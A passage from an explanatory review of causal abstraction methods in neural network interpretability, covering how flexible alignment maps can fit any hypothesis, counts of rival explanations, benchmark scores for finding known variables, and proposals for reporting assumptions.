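- One can match the order of steps in the algorithm to the order of computation in the network.
- The network solves the task.

The running example shows why this is plausible, though the following sketch is a deduction from the assumptions, not the published proof. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer holds A + C and that no information bypasses the layer. She builds a map that gives each activation vector a code with two parts, the value of A + C and a label for the input. A swap combines the source's value, 9, with the label of the base (4, 2, 8), whose own value is 12. No input has this code, so the map can send it back to any spare activation vector. She picks one that makes the later layers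 output 11, as her hypothesis predicts. With 19 possible sums and 1,000 inputs, there are 18,000 mixed codes to fill in this way. The map is a lookup table of these outputs, and she could build one for any other hypothesis by the same method.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. They compared selected neurons, orthogonal matrices and reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated maps that remain invertible. The first task is to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) and (x₃ = x₄) have the same truth value. They tested the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities before comparing them. With orthogonal maps, accuracy for this hypothesis fell sharply at the third layer. With reversible networks as the maps, it was close to perfect at every layer, and it was above 80% even when the network being analyzed was untrained and had random weights.

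The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts introduce two people, say that one of them gave something away, and leave out the name of the recipient. The high-level model computes whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the recipient accordingly. With a reversible network as the alignment map, the untrained models reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every size. The 410-million-parameter model only begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer reversible map was nearly perfect throughout training. The orthogonal map became accurate only as the model did.

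The random networks are the most informative case because they do not solve the task. The theorem therefore does not cover them, and nobody would say that they implement the algorithm, so the map must have supplied much of the missing computation. But trained maps do not fit every hypothesis. When the hypothesis was that the network copies x₁ and uses it later, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the layers encode x₁ but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

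### Limits on the map compared with limits on the mixing function

The result resembles the impossibility theorem for nonlinear independent component analysis, in which an unrestricted mixing function allows infinitely many sets of independent hidden variables. In both cases, one remedy is to permit only linear functions. Restricting the mixing function makes an assumption about how the data arose, which is true or false of the system, while restricting the alignment map limits which explanations the researcher will consider. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, as the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues store tokens, a linear search may miss it.

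Paired data can remove the need to restrict the mixing function. Brehmer and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing, and under their conditions even a very flexible encoder that reproduces the pairs must recover the true variables up to order and relabelling. A flexible alignment map that reproduces the predicted outputs is not guaranteed to recover them.

The reason is how the second member of the pair is produced. In the theorems, both observations are data, and a rival model has to fit them as they are. In an interchange intervention, the base and source activations are data, but the alignment map itself produces the patched activations when it translates the swapped code back. A flexible map can therefore determine the state being tested, and that state need not correspond to any input. A rotation leaves much less room for this. This comparison is a deduction, but it explains why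 flexibility that is harmless in the theorems can invalidate an interchange intervention.

Even a linear map may not be unique. Suppose a layer stores P twice, in h₁ and h₃, and later layers use only h₁. The output is 16 whether we swap h₁ alone or swap the direction (h₁ + h₃)/√2, which changes both copies. The outputs therefore do not determine whether the unused copy belongs to the site.

### Counting the explanations that pass

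Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing explanations for networks small enough to search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, and then followed two common strategies for explaining the network.

In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 minimal mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

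As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates.

These mappings assign intervals of neuron activations to 0 or 1, so they are far simpler than the maps of Sutter and colleagues, yet the explanation was still not unique. But XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from the added noise, and therefore only 16 ordered pairs, so many of the rival explanations might fail on a task with more inputs. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. They did not count algorithms or mappings for that network, so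 the experiment shows only that circuits are not unique at that scale.

### Scores on known variables

Mueller and colleagues measure how well methods find a variable the researcher has specified. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers and sets of pairs, with the best layer in brackets. All the methods except distributed alignment search and the whole-vector swap learn which existing neurons or sparse autoencoder features to swap.

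| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the correct choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
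| Carry in two-digit addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry in two-digit addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

Distributed alignment search does best in five of the six rows. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because it is the only method that learns its features under supervision from the causal model, while the other selection methods use that supervision only to choose among existing features. The 100% for the whole vector in the second row is not evidence of a separate variable, because replacing the whole vector late in the network copies over the source's answer.

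The carry is the 1 that moves to the tens column when the units add up to 10 or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma scores as no better than chance and the Llama scores as a faint sign of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it nonlinearly.

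*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure. The researchers used the learned-mask version of the method to search for the carry in two checkpoints of a language model. They chose pairs whose predicted answers differed in only one digit. The search selected about half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, but patching them on held-out problems produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other.

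Failures like this make successes more informative, because they show that a rotation with a limited number of directions can't fit every hypothesis, even with labels for every pair. But Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a more flexible map might find a carry in the same models, and the score alone would not show whether the model or the map computed it.

### Sorting inputs by where an abstraction holds

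An intermediate score can mean that a hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs or exactly right for some of them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
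4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃. A site that supposedly held the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The well-explained group was mainly inputs where o₁ AND o₂ was false. The answer for these inputs is o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ passes the test on them. The researchers therefore added o₁ AND o₂ as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable separated o₁ from o₂. The result also distinguished the algorithm from (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃), which gives the same answer for every input.

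In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short descriptions of who did what and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it looks up the answer by the description's position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The well-explained group contained questions about the first three descriptions and the last, and the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. An earlier study had found this pattern by inspecting each position, whereas this test found it through the swaps. A classifier using the model's internal features then picked out inputs on which accuracy was 98%.

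High accuracy within a group can also be trivial. In a third test, a search for the language spoken in a city scored 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the output, so a site with no effect on the output would also score well. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure to represent language in general.

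Fixing an input can have a similar effect in the running example. If B is 5 in every input, P is always A + 5, and a site that holds only A passes every test for P. For example, patching (2, 5, 7) into (4, 5, 8) gives 15 whether the site holds P or only A. Sorting the inputs also cannot distinguish a site that holds P from one that holds both A and B, because the two hypotheses make the same prediction for every pair and so give the same connections between inputs. Both points are deductions. Li, Tan and colleagues add that their method needs a task and a hypothesis to start from, and that they have tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

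### The case for causal abstraction

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but finding it may require complete knowledge of the network's activations and outputs. They call this an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low, although maps generalised to unseen sentences in their other experiments. A lookup table of answers should fail when the inputs are new enough, so testing on very different inputs is a partial safeguard. Sutter and colleagues also found that the orthogonal map followed the language model's own progress more closely than the flexible maps did. They therefore lean towards linear maps, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. The orthogonal map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

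Some ties between hypotheses don't count against the method, because a high-level model is supposed to leave out detail. If a layer holds A and B and the later layers use them only through their sum, the model with P correctly predicts every swap of that site. The model with A and B describes the same network in finer detail, and both models can be true. The XOR results are more troubling because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and still found different algorithms that passed. But they acknowledge that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

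Geiger and colleagues make the stronger claim that causal abstraction determines how a network does achieve its behaviour, not just how it might. For a fixed alignment and a perfect score on all pairs, this is true of the site's effect on the output. It is not true of how the network computed the site's contents, because the search for P can succeed on the raw inputs.

Lin and Liu, in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind such claims. They argue that a high score from distributed alignment search leaves two assumptions untested: that the correspondence between the high-level model and the network is faithful, and that the optimiser found a real alignment instead of a statistical artefact. Their protocol has five parts:

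- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section.
- Test each core assumption, or say what evidence would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers, or in a second sample of 30. The first sample is small and deliberately chosen. The second is weak evidence because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which wouldn't usually show whether a paper has such a section. But the case for disclosure does not depend on these counts.

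A useful report of the claim that a layer holds P would state that the map was orthogonal, how many directions it swapped and how the researcher drew the pairs. It would also state whether a search for A alone succeeded at the same site, whether the search for P succeeded on an untrained copy of the network, and the earliest point in the network where it succeeded. If the search for P already succeeds at the input, the researcher can still claim that the output depends on A and B through their sum, but not that the network adds them at the layer being studied.
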